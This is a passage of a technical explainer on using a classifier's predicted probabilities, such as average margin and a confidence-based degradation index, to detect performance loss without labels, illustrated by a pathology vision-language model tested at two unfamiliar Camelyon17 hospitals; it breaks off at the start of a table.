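# Predicted probabilities as a label-free sign that a classifier is failing on shifted data

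## Predicted probabilities, thresholds and shifted data

A binary classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of two classes. Most compute a probability for one of the classes and compare it with a fixed cut-off, so the probability also shows how close each decision was to going the other way. When a classifier works well, it gives clearly different probabilities to positive and negative cases. On data unlike the data used to develop it, the probabilities for both groups can move closer to the cut-off, and the classifier makes more mistakes. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) found this pattern in a model that classifies tissue images, at one of two hospitals whose images were new to the model.

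A classifier's predicted probabilities are available as soon as it runs, while the correct labels may arrive months later or never. This makes the probabilities attractive as a warning sign that the classifier is failing. How reliable the sign is depends on what has changed in the data and on what the probabilities meant before the change.

### From image to decision

Take a small square patch from a digital image of a microscope slide. It contains tumour (the positive class) or only normal tissue (the negative class). The model turns the patch into a single real number $z$, the logit, which is higher the more the patch resembles the tumours the model has learned from. The logistic function then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

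$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of exactly 0.5, a logit of 1.39 gives 0.80, and a logit of −0.12 gives 0.47.

The model that Guan and Zhou examined reaches its probability by a slightly different route. It is a vision-language model, meaning that it represents images and sentences as vectors in one common space. It measures how similar the patch is to a sentence describing a tumour patch and to a sentence describing a normal one, multiplies both similarities by a constant, and converts the two results into probabilities with the softmax function. With only two classes this is the logistic function again, and the logit is the difference between the two scaled similarities. If the constant were 100, similarities of 0.31 and 0.30 would give a logit of 1 and a tumour probability of 0.73. (So a tiny gap in raw similarity can become a fairly assertive probability, and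 nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that 73% of such patches contain tumour.)

The decision threshold $t$ turns the probability into a label. A patch with $p \ge t$ counts as tumour and any other patch as normal. A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but the right value depends on how harmful a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% with ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets one.

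Confidence is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts, so it equals $p$ for a positive prediction and $1-p$ for a negative one. The margin is the distance $|p-t|$ between the probability and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, confidence is 0.5 plus the margin, so the two carry the same information. For example, a patch with $p = 0.47$ has a margin of 0.03 and a confidence of 0.53. At other thresholds this relation does not hold. A woman with a malignancy probability of 0.2 is above the ADNEX threshold of 0.1, so the model predicts "high risk" with a margin of 0.1 and a confidence of only 0.2.

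### Checking the decisions against the truth

The table below contains invented probabilities for two batches of ten patches each. The first batch represents reference data, on which the model is known to perform acceptably, and the second represents data from a new laboratory. The threshold is 0.5.

| | Reference batch | New batch |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour probability of the five tumour patches | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.62, 0.56, 0.53, 0.47, 0.44 |
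| Tumour probability of the five normal patches | 0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.57, 0.54, 0.48, 0.45, 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.097 | 0.235 |
| Average margin | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes. In the reference batch there are four true positives (tumour patches at or above the threshold), one false negative (the tumour patch at 0.40), four true negatives and one false positive (the normal patch at 0.60). Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here eight out of ten. In a real study, Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to 894 women at the 10% threshold and counted 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives, an accuracy of 0.79. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the model correctly identified 95% of the malignant tumours (its sensitivity) but only 64% of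 the benign ones (its specificity).

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen actual positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen actual negative. The reference batch has 25 pairs of one tumour patch and one normal patch, and the tumour patch scores higher in 24 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.96. In the new batch the tumour patch scores higher in 15 of 25 pairs, which gives 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can fail to detect serious failures. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

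The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal. Lower scores are better. A tumour patch given a probability of 0.95 contributes 0.0025, and one given 0.40 contributes 0.36. With equal numbers of each class, a useless model that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25, so the classifier's score of 0.235 on the new batch is only slightly better.

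Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a hundred patches each have a tumour probability of 0.7, about seventy should contain tumour. Ten patches are too few to check this, but 894 women were enough to show that ADNEX was poorly calibrated. They had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its probabilities, although its AUC was high, at 0.91. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years, during which their ranking of patients held steady while their calibration worsened.

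### The split histogram and the pooled histogram

A list of probabilities for thousands of patches is unreadable, so a histogram is used instead. A split histogram is more informative, with one set of bars for the actual positives and another for the actual negatives on the same axis from 0 to 1. Van Calster and colleagues include this kind of plot among the few things that every evaluation of a medical prediction model should report. In the tumour example, good separation means that most normal patches are near 0, most tumour patches are near 1 and few are in between. Good separation can also be less symmetrical. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the malignant ones spread over the moderate and high range with no sharp peak.

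A classifier can also separate the groups perfectly and still fail because the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose every normal patch scored between 0.05 and 0.20 and every tumour patch between 0.30 and 0.45. The AUC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every tumour patch.

It is easy to draw the wrong split histogram by confusing actual positives with true positives. Actual positives are all the tumour patches, whatever the model predicted, while true positives are only the tumour patches it got right. As Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues explain in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025), a score at or above the threshold can only be a true or a false positive, and a score below it can only be a true or a false negative. True positives and true negatives therefore never overlap, however bad the model is. In the new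 batch above, the true positives have probabilities of 0.53, 0.56 and 0.62, and the true negatives have 0.38, 0.45 and 0.48. A plot of those six patches has a clean gap at the threshold, even though the model got the other four patches in the batch wrong. The overlap that matters is between the groups defined by true label, and the errors are the patches on the wrong side of the threshold for their group.

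Drawing the split histogram requires the labels. Without them, all the probabilities go into a single pooled histogram, and this is all that a monitor attached to a deployed classifier has to work with. If $\pi$ is the share of actual positives, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the histograms of the actual positives and actual negatives (each scaled to a total of 1), the pooled histogram is

$$h(p) = \pi\,h_1(p) + (1-\pi)\,h_0(p)$$

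The monitor has $h$. It does not have $\pi$, $h_1$ or $h_0$, and many combinations of the three produce the same $h$.

Sorted and without labels, the new batch's probabilities are 0.38, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48, 0.53, 0.54, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.62. Accuracy would be 100% if the five highest all belonged to tumour patches and zero if the five lowest did. In the table it is 60%. The pooled histogram is identical in all three cases, so it cannot be used to determine accuracy. The average margin can be computed without labels, and it fell from 0.30 to 0.06. Such a fall relative to reference data is a collapse toward the threshold. It accompanies more errors under certain conditions, which need to be specified. It gives no information about confident errors, which are wrong predictions far from the threshold, such as a tumour patch with a probability of 0.03.

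Guan and colleagues formalise monitoring with and without labels. With labels, a monitor compares a performance measure such as accuracy with its value on a validation set, and reports degradation when the drop exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. Without labels, it compares the current distribution of outputs with an earlier one, and reports a change when the distance between them is too large. Drawing conclusions about performance from the output comparison requires an assumption about how the data have changed.

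### Three kinds of shift

The usual classification starts from the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ and asks which part of it has moved.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic applying to both. Performance can suffer because the model is more accurate on some inputs than on others. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a classifier to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and its sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups. The lowest figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a group with about 1% of the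 images. A clinic that began to see more patients from the groups with low sensitivity would miss more disease, even if the relation between photograph and diagnosis had not changed.

Prevalence shift, also known as label shift, is a change in the share of positives, $P(Y)$, while each class looks the same as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses seasonal influenza as its example. In the formula for the pooled histogram, only $\pi$ changes. AUC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but measures such as positive predictive value and accuracy change. Among the 894 women in the ADNEX data, 49% had a malignant tumour, and 72% of those the model flagged had one. If the same model were used at the same threshold in a clinic where only 10% of tumours were malignant, and each class looked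 the same, positive predictive value would drop from 72% to about 23% and accuracy from 0.79 to about 0.67.

Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. New clinical guidelines can cause it, since the same patient may then deserve a different label. In the tumour example, pathologists might revise their criteria so that a borderline tissue type now counts as tumour. The strict definition holds the distribution of inputs fixed. A frozen model given the same inputs produces the same outputs, so the pooled histogram does not change even as errors increase. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, accordingly treats detecting concept shift as inherently requiring labels.

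Real changes do not always fit one of these categories. A new scanner changes the images but not the disease, as in covariate shift, but it can also change $P(Y \mid X)$. If it blurs the detail that distinguishes tumour from normal tissue, a patient whose image looks normal may now be more likely to have a tumour. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call a change of scanner acquisition shift, because it changes how the same anatomy appears in an image. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* defines covariate shift without requiring a fixed relation between inputs and outcome, because an unmeasured factor can affect both.

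Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) note in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that estimating performance without labels is impossible if one assumes nothing about the shift, so they adopt the strict covariate-shift assumption. One cannot tell from unlabelled data whether this assumption holds at a particular hospital.

### Why the labels are late or missing

The most common reason for not having labels is cost. An expert has to examine the tissue patches to label them, which is the work the classifier was meant to save. Castro and colleagues also mention that the laboratory tests that confirm a first diagnosis are expensive. Other labels take time. For example, nobody can score a prediction of death within 30 days until the 30 days are over. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and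 cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

The labels that do arrive can mislead, because people often choose which cases to label based on how they look. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesions, which doctors biopsy only if they look suspicious, so the biopsied lesions are a poor sample of all lesions. A deployed classifier can cause the same problem. If pathologists re-examine only the patches it marks as tumour, they will find its false positives but not its false negatives, so a model that has started to miss tumours may look no worse than before.

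## A pathology model at two unfamiliar hospitals

Testing whether a classifier's outputs can substitute for missing labels requires labelled data. Researchers compute the warning signal without the labels, then use the labels only to check whether the signal was right. Guan and Zhou ran such a test on a pathology model, using tissue from five Dutch hospitals.

### Five hospitals and three scanners

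The images come from Camelyon17, a public collection of digitised lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. Pathologists examine these nodes to find out whether the cancer has begun to spread, and the metastases can be as small as a single cell (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018, *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*). Experienced observers outlined the metastases on 50 of the slides, ten from each hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data, cuts those 50 slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels include at least one pixel of outlined tumour.

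Guan and Zhou pooled sites 1 to 3 as reference data (33,560 patches) and treated site 4 (34,904 patches) and site 5 (85,054 patches) as the new hospitals. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour. Slides from the reference hospitals were all scanned with the same type of scanner, a Pannoramic, while those from site 4 were scanned with a Hamamatsu and those from site 5 with a Philips. *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) describes the same arrangement. According to Litjens and colleagues, the Hamamatsu was at Utrecht's university hospital and the Philips at LabPON, a pathology laboratory in Hengelo. These locations suggest which institutions sites 4 and 5 are, but Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Field for Histopathology* that no authenticated key links the centre numbers to named hospitals.

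The hospitals differ in staining as well as in scanner, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation in these images. Guan and Zhou are therefore comparing whole hospitals, and they can't attribute a drop in performance to the scanner alone.

### Two sentences as a classifier

The model, PathGen-CLIP, is a vision-language model trained on captioned images. Training moves each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. In *PathGen-1.6M*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut 1.6 million patches from about 7,300 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples, and used other AI models to caption them. They trained PathGen-CLIP on these pairs, then on about 700,000 more from sources such as medical articles, teaching videos and Twitter posts.

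A model trained this way can sort images into classes without labelled examples of them, if someone can describe the classes in words. Sun and colleagues tested this on nine pathology datasets. On PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph node patches from an earlier Camelyon release, PathGen-CLIP was 89.2% accurate, compared with 53.9% for OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP model.

Guan and Zhou described tumour tissue with the sentence "An H&E image of a tumor patch", and normal tissue with the same sentence except that "normal" replaced "tumor". (H&E stands for haematoxylin and eosin, the usual purple and pink stain.) The model rescales the vectors of the patch and both sentences to length 1. Call the results $\hat z$ for the patch, $\hat t_T$ for the tumour sentence and $\hat t_N$ for the normal sentence. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if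 they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This cosine is the similarity that the model multiplies by a constant, $\alpha$, before it applies softmax:

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha \hat z^\top \hat t_T}}{e^{\alpha \hat z^\top \hat t_T}+e^{\alpha \hat z^\top \hat t_N}}, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,\hat z^\top(\hat t_T-\hat t_N)$$

The second equation rearranges the first to make it easier to work out how the classifier will behave on new data. The probability is 0.5 when the patch is equally similar to both sentences, so the wording of the sentences sets the decision boundary, without any labelled patches. The image vector has 512 dimensions, but the probability depends only on its component along the direction of the difference between the two sentence vectors. A new stain could therefore move the image vectors a long way in other directions with almost no effect on the probabilities,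 while a much smaller movement along this direction could push many patches across the threshold.

The constant $\alpha$ affects confidence but not ranking. Doubling it would double every logit and push every probability away from 0.5 without changing the AUC. An average margin therefore means little on its own and can't be compared between models with different constants. Guan and Zhou avoid this problem by freezing the model, so that $\alpha$, the sentences and all the other parameters are the same at every hospital.

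They tried only one pair of sentences, though, and models of this type can be sensitive to wording. *PathLang* (2026) tested several with paraphrases, and PathGen-CLIP scored 0.108 for prediction consistency on Camelyon16 and zero on Camelyon17. These scores probably don't carry over directly, because the accuracy on Camelyon17 was only 0.27. That would be far worse than guessing on a balanced two-class task, which suggests the task had more classes. Still, a different pair of sentences would give a different direction and boundary, which might change the results at the two hospitals.

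### Two large input shifts and one loss of performance

Guan and Zhou first measured how far the images from each new hospital lay from the reference images. They built a free toolbox for this, DomainSAT, which offers thirteen ways to detect a shift, and used four measures:

- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps both sets of data into a space where differences in the shape of their distributions become differences between averages, and measures the distance between those averages.
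- The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- The Mahalanobis distance is a distance from the centre of the reference data, scaled by how much the reference data vary in each direction.
- The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its AUC as the score.

The raw scores have no common scale, so Guan and Zhou expressed each as a multiple of a baseline. For the baseline, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from the reference data and averaged the batches' distances to the full reference set. They then drew 20 batches of 5,000 from each new hospital, with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, and divided each batch's distance to the reference set by the baseline.

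| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times baseline | about 25 times baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times baseline | about 270 times baseline |
| C2ST | about twice baseline | about twice baseline |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

For C2ST, twice the baseline is close to the maximum. A classifier trying to tell reference patches from other reference patches should have an AUC of about 0.5. Twice that is an AUC near 1, which means C2ST told the hospitals apart almost perfectly.

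The large multiples also need care because the baseline batches come from the same pool they are compared with. Their distances reflect only sampling noise and would shrink further if the batches were larger, so a multiple of 25 means 25 times that noise. A more demanding baseline would have been the distance between one reference hospital and the other two, since hospitals differ even when nothing is wrong. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that in nine of ten pathology models, the 200 nearest neighbours of a patch's image vector depended more on the medical centre than on the type of cancer. A sensitive input test would therefore probably raise an alarm at almost any new hospital.

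Performance fell only at site 4. Guan and Zhou report changes in AUC rather than the AUC itself, but an upper limit can be worked out from them. AUC cannot exceed 1, and the best batches from site 5 gained about 0.06, so the reference AUC was at most about 0.94 and the AUC at site 4 was at most about 0.71. This means the model ranked at least about 29% of the pairs of one tumour patch and one normal patch from site 4 in the wrong order. At site 5, which was twice as far from the reference by the Mahalanobis measure, the model did slightly better than on the reference data.

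Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it registers any change in appearance without indicating whether the change matters to the classifier. This fits the geometry of the model, in which movement in most directions has little effect on the probability. A measure of input shift can also miss a change that does matter. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, found that a change of scanner halved the performance of a model that detects dividing cells, and that a standard measure of distance between the image sets did not reflect the loss.

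PathGen-CLIP lost no accuracy at site 5, but conventional image classifiers do badly there. Koh and colleagues chose site 5 as the benchmark's final test because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained conventional classifiers on the reference hospitals, and the average accuracy was 93.2% at those hospitals, 84.9% at site 4 and 70.3% at site 5. (Part of the gap between the two new sites exists because they stopped training when accuracy at site 4 was highest.) *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a classifier with the same architecture, and its accuracy fell in the same order, from 96.6% on the reference hospitals to 78.7% at site 4 and 67.3% at site 5.

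One reason may be that the conventional classifiers were trained on data from the reference hospitals, whereas PathGen-CLIP had never trained on images from any of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. Guan and Zhou chose this design because hospitals that buy an AI product usually can't get its training data, so they have to use early deployment data as the baseline. Data that differ greatly from this baseline need not differ greatly from the model's training data. Site 5 may have been closer to PathGen-CLIP's training images than the reference hospitals were.

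### The three histograms

Guan and Zhou then plotted a split histogram of the tumour probabilities for each of the three sets. On the reference data, normal and tumour patches are well separated, with most normal patches near 0 and most tumour patches near 1. At site 4 the two groups overlap substantially, and the model often gives ambiguous probabilities, such as 47% for tumour and 53% for normal. More tumour patches fall below the threshold and more normal patches above it. At site 5 the groups remain well separated, despite the larger input shift.

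Since a split histogram requires labels, Guan and Zhou also reduced the pooled probabilities of each batch to a single number.

### The confidence-based degradation index

The confidence-based degradation index (CDI) has two versions, both of which run from 0 to 1 at a threshold of 0.5. The margin version is twice the average margin of the $n$ predictions in a batch:

$$\text{CDI}_M = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-t|$$

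Guan and Zhou set $t$ to 0.5 because the two classes are about equally common in their data. CDI_M is 0 if every probability is 0.5, and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1.

The entropy version uses the Shannon entropy of each prediction, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a probability of 0 or 1:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad \text{CDI}_H = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

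The following table applies both to two invented batches of five predictions each.

| | Five confident predictions | Five ambiguous predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour probabilities | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.58, 0.53, 0.47, 0.45, 0.40 |
| Margins | 0.48, 0.45, 0.40, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.08, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 |
| Average margin | 0.444 | 0.058 |
| CDI_M | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Entropies | 0.14, 0.29, 0.47, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.97 |
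| Average entropy | 0.299 | 0.988 |
| CDI_H | 0.70 | 0.01 |

To use the index as a monitor, one subtracts its value on the reference data from its value on the new batch. If the first batch were the reference and the second came from a new hospital, CDI_M would change by −0.77 and CDI_H by −0.69. A negative change means the model is less confident than on the reference data, which Guan and Zhou treat as a sign of degradation.

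The two versions weight changes in predicted probability differently. When a prediction moves from 0.99 to 0.90, its contribution falls by 0.18 in CDI_M and by 0.39 in CDI_H. When it moves from 0.60 to 0.51, its contribution again falls by 0.18 in CDI_M, but by only 0.03 in CDI_H. Entropy is nearly flat around 0.5, so CDI_H mostly reflects the loss of very confident predictions and hardly distinguishes a slightly ambiguous prediction from a completely ambiguous one. CDI_H's formula also has no threshold, so for a classifier with a threshold of 0.1, it would still measure closeness to 0.5 instead of closeness to the threshold.

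Neither version depends on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ would leave both versions unchanged, even though it would turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

### What the batches showed

For the main result, Guan and Zhou again drew 20 balanced batches of 5,000 patches from each new hospital, and computed the change in the index and the change in AUC for each batch. At site 4, CDI_M fell in every batch, by 0.05 to 0.06, and AUC fell by 0.23 to 0.25. At site 5, CDI_M rose in every batch, by 0.09 to 0.12, and AUC rose by 0.03 to 0.06. CDI_H went down at site 4 and up at site 5 as well. (This is weak confirmation, since both versions summarise the same probabilities.)

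So the direction was right in all 40 batches, and the input-shift scores could not have made that distinction. The sizes are harder to interpret. CDI_M is twice the average margin, so the average margin at site 4 fell by only 0.025 to 0.03. The model's average confidence was less than three percentage points below its reference value, even though its ranking of patches had become much worse. The average margin falls by 0.386, about 14 times as much, between the invented confident and ambiguous predictions in the table above.

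Such a small fall does not fit well with predictions collapsing onto 0.5. The predictions on the reference data may already have been less confident than the histograms suggest, leaving little margin to lose. Alternatively, many patches from site 4 may have moved to the wrong side of the threshold and kept much of their margin, in which case the index picked up only the part of the failure that came with lower confidence. Absolute values of CDI_M, or the average margin of the wrong predictions alone, would help distinguish between these explanations.

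The index and the AUC also don't change in proportion. At site 4, the index changed by about 0.055 and the AUC by about 0.24. At site 5, the index changed by nearly twice as much, but the AUC changed by only about 0.045. The size of the gain at site 5 therefore couldn't have predicted the size of the loss at site 4, and the data don't show how large a fall in CDI_M a hospital should tolerate. Guan and Zhou measured AUC, not accuracy, so the experiment also doesn't show how many more patches the model misclassified at the 0.5 threshold.

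### Forty batches, but only two shifts

The 40 bars in Guan and Zhou's plots come from repeated samples of the same two pools of patches, so they are not 40 independent confirmations. For each site, 20 batches of 5,000 make 100,000 patches. Site 4 has only 34,904 patches, so each must appear in almost three batches on average. Site 5 has 85,054, so some of its patches must also appear more than once.

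The batches agree about as closely as random samples of this size should. With an AUC of around 0.7, drawing 2,500 tumour patches and 2,500 normal patches at random gives a standard error of about 0.007, so 20 draws should spread over less than 0.03. The observed spread at site 4 was about 0.02. The batches therefore show that 5,000 patches are enough to measure the index and the AUC of one hospital's pool precisely, which is useful for designing a monitor. They don't show that the relation between the two would hold at another hospital, or even for other slides from the same one.

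The patches aren't independent of each other either. Each hospital contributed only ten annotated slides, and Koh and colleagues cut them into overlapping squares, so neighbouring patches share pixels. When Siddique and colleagues evaluated their own classifiers at the same two hospitals, they accounted for this by resampling whole patients instead of single patches. There were only eight patient groups at site 4 and nine at site 5. As Litjens and colleagues explain, these "patients" are artificial groups of slides from the same hospital, so even the number of groups is only a rough guide to the number of independent cases. One of the classifiers, a convolutional network trained on the reference hospitals, had an AUC of 0.735 at site 4, with a 95% interval from 0.393 to 0.869. PathGen-CLIP might be less variable, but an interval this wide is a reason not to read too much into a spread of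 0.02.

The study has two observations if each hospital counts as one. An indicator that rose or fell at random would match the direction of the AUC at both hospitals one time in four. The histograms make coincidence less plausible because they provide a mechanism for the link at site 4, but they come from the same two hospitals.

Guan and Zhou also attribute all the differences in performance to the shift in the images, since the model had never trained on any of these hospitals. But the patches from site 4 could also be harder to classify. Koh and colleagues checked for this at site 5 by moving one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the main problem there was unfamiliarity rather than difficult tissue. Nobody has made the equivalent check for PathGen-CLIP at site 4. Siddique and colleagues report that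 their own main classifier reached an AUC of 0.936 at that hospital, so its patches can at least be classified.

The study covers one model and one task, and results on these slides vary between models. Koh and colleagues trained ten copies of the same classifier that differed only in their random starting point, and the standard deviation of their accuracies at site 5 was 6.4 percentage points. They caution that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough, because results at another can be very different.

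The equal class sizes are perhaps the largest departure from practice. Koh and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding most of the normal patches. Litjens and colleagues note that the vast majority of sentinel lymph nodes contain no metastasis. According to the 2026 Hugging Face dataset card for MiniCAMELYON, a smaller selection from the same slides, well under 1% of patches would contain tumour if the tissue were sampled evenly. A deployed monitor could not rebalance the classes, because that requires labels.

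Unlike AUC, CDI depends on the balance of classes, because it averages over all the patches together. Suppose a model has a CDI_M of 0.6 on tumour patches and 0.9 on normal ones. In a balanced batch the index is 0.75. In a batch with 1% tumour it is almost 0.90, although the values for tumour and normal patches have not changed. The difference of almost 0.15 is larger than either change Guan and Zhou measured at the two hospitals.

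## When a smaller margin means more errors

At the two new hospitals, CDI_M and AUC moved in the same direction. A calibrated model should show something like this, because its average margin mathematically determines its expected accuracy.

### From margin to accuracy

Take a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5. If it gives a patch a tumour probability of 0.8, it predicts tumour and is right with a probability of 0.8. If it gives a patch 0.3, it predicts normal tissue and is right with a probability of 0.7. In general, the chance of being right is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is the confidence. The larger of the two is always 0.5 plus the distance from 0.5, so averaging over a batch gives

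$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i) = \frac12+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\tfrac12\right| = \frac{1+\text{CDI}_M}{2}$$

Each drop of 0.10 in CDI_M therefore lowers expected accuracy by five percentage points. The invented reference batch of ten patches had an average margin of 0.30, so its CDI_M was 0.60 and its expected accuracy was 0.80, which matched its actual accuracy. The invented batch from the new laboratory had an average margin of 0.06, so its expected accuracy was 0.56, while its actual accuracy was 0.60.

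At other thresholds the margin alone isn't enough. A calibrated model is right with probability $p$ when it predicts the positive class and $1-p$ when it predicts the negative class, wherever the threshold lies. If $q$ is the share of cases at or above the threshold $t$, the expected accuracy is

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-t| + t\,q+(1-t)(1-q)$$

At $t=0.5$ the last two terms always add up to 0.5, but at other thresholds their sum depends on how many cases the model flags. With a threshold of 0.1, as for ADNEX, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18 both have a margin of 0.08. A "low risk" prediction at 0.02 is right 98% of the time, while a "high risk" prediction at 0.18 is right only 18% of the time.

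Nobody who chooses a threshold of 0.1 is trying to maximise accuracy, though. That threshold makes sense if missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily. If each missed case counts $1-t$ and each false alarm counts $t$, the expected harm per case for a calibrated model is

$$\text{expected harm} = \tfrac12\left(t+\bar p-2t\bar p-\text{average margin}\right)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability. So if the average probability stays the same, a smaller margin means more harm at any threshold, even though it need not mean lower accuracy.

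The same reasoning works for metrics other than accuracy. For any metric that is an average over individual cases, Białek and colleagues weight the value the metric would have if the case were positive by $p$, and the value if it were negative by $1-p$.

### What changes without calibration

No real model is perfectly calibrated. Let $G$ be the average confidence minus the actual accuracy, so that a positive $G$ means the model is overconfident and a negative one means it is underconfident. At a threshold of 0.5, the following holds for any model:

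$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+\text{CDI}_M}{2}-G, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{change in CDI}_M}{2}-\text{change in }G$$

A monitor that only compares new data with reference data therefore needs $G$ to stay the same, but it doesn't need a calibrated model. For example, a model that is always ten points overconfident would still lose five points of accuracy for every fall of 0.10 in CDI_M. However, $G$ depends on the labels, and a shift in the data can change it.

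Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the accuracy estimate can't exceed the average absolute gap, over all cases, between the predicted probability and the observed frequency on the new data. The error can be smaller than this average because overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others.

### The pathology figures do not fit a calibrated model

Guan and Zhou measured a fall in CDI_M of 0.05 to 0.06 at site 4. If $G$ had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.5 to 3 percentage points, which looks very small compared with an AUC loss of 0.23 to 0.25.

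The figures don't contradict each other outright, because a model's AUC can fall without any change in its accuracy. This happens when the model gets worse at ranking patches that are on the same side of the threshold.

Calibration, however, limits how far accuracy and AUC can diverge. In a batch with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, a calibrated model with accuracy $a$ must have an AUC between $a$ and $1-2(1-a)^2$. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. For a calibrated model, the curve bends only one way and is furthest above the diagonal at the 0.5 threshold. These two facts give the lower and upper limits on AUC.

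So if a classifier stays calibrated and loses three points of accuracy, its AUC can fall by at most 0.155 (from 0.875 to 0.72, when accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.72). PathGen-CLIP's AUC fell by at least 0.23, so it can't have been calibrated both on the reference data and at site 4. Either it was underconfident on the reference data, with better ranking than its margins suggested, or it was overconfident at site 4, or both.

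The change in $G$ was probably large. If the logits in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC loss of this size typically means a loss of about 20 points of accuracy. CDI_M accounts for about three of those points, and the other 17 would come from a rise in $G$. The figures for site 5 are much more consistent with each other. CDI_M rose by 0.09 to 0.12, which implies a gain of 4.5 to 6 points of accuracy, and that is plausible given an AUC gain of 0.03 to 0.06.

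### One classifier changed in four ways

An invented classifier helps show when the margin tracks accuracy. Suppose half the patches contain tumour, and the logits are normally distributed with mean +2 for tumour patches, mean −2 for normal patches, and standard deviation 2 for both. This classifier is perfectly calibrated because tumour patches are $e^z$ times as common as normal ones at a logit of $z$, which matches the odds that the logistic function gives.

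The table shows the effects of four changes to the logits. The author calculated all the figures. N(2, 2) is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the last column is $(1+\text{CDI}_M)/2$.

| | Logits of tumour patches | Logits of normal patches | Accuracy | AUC | CDI_M | Accuracy implied by CDI_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | N(2, 2) | N(−2, 2) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
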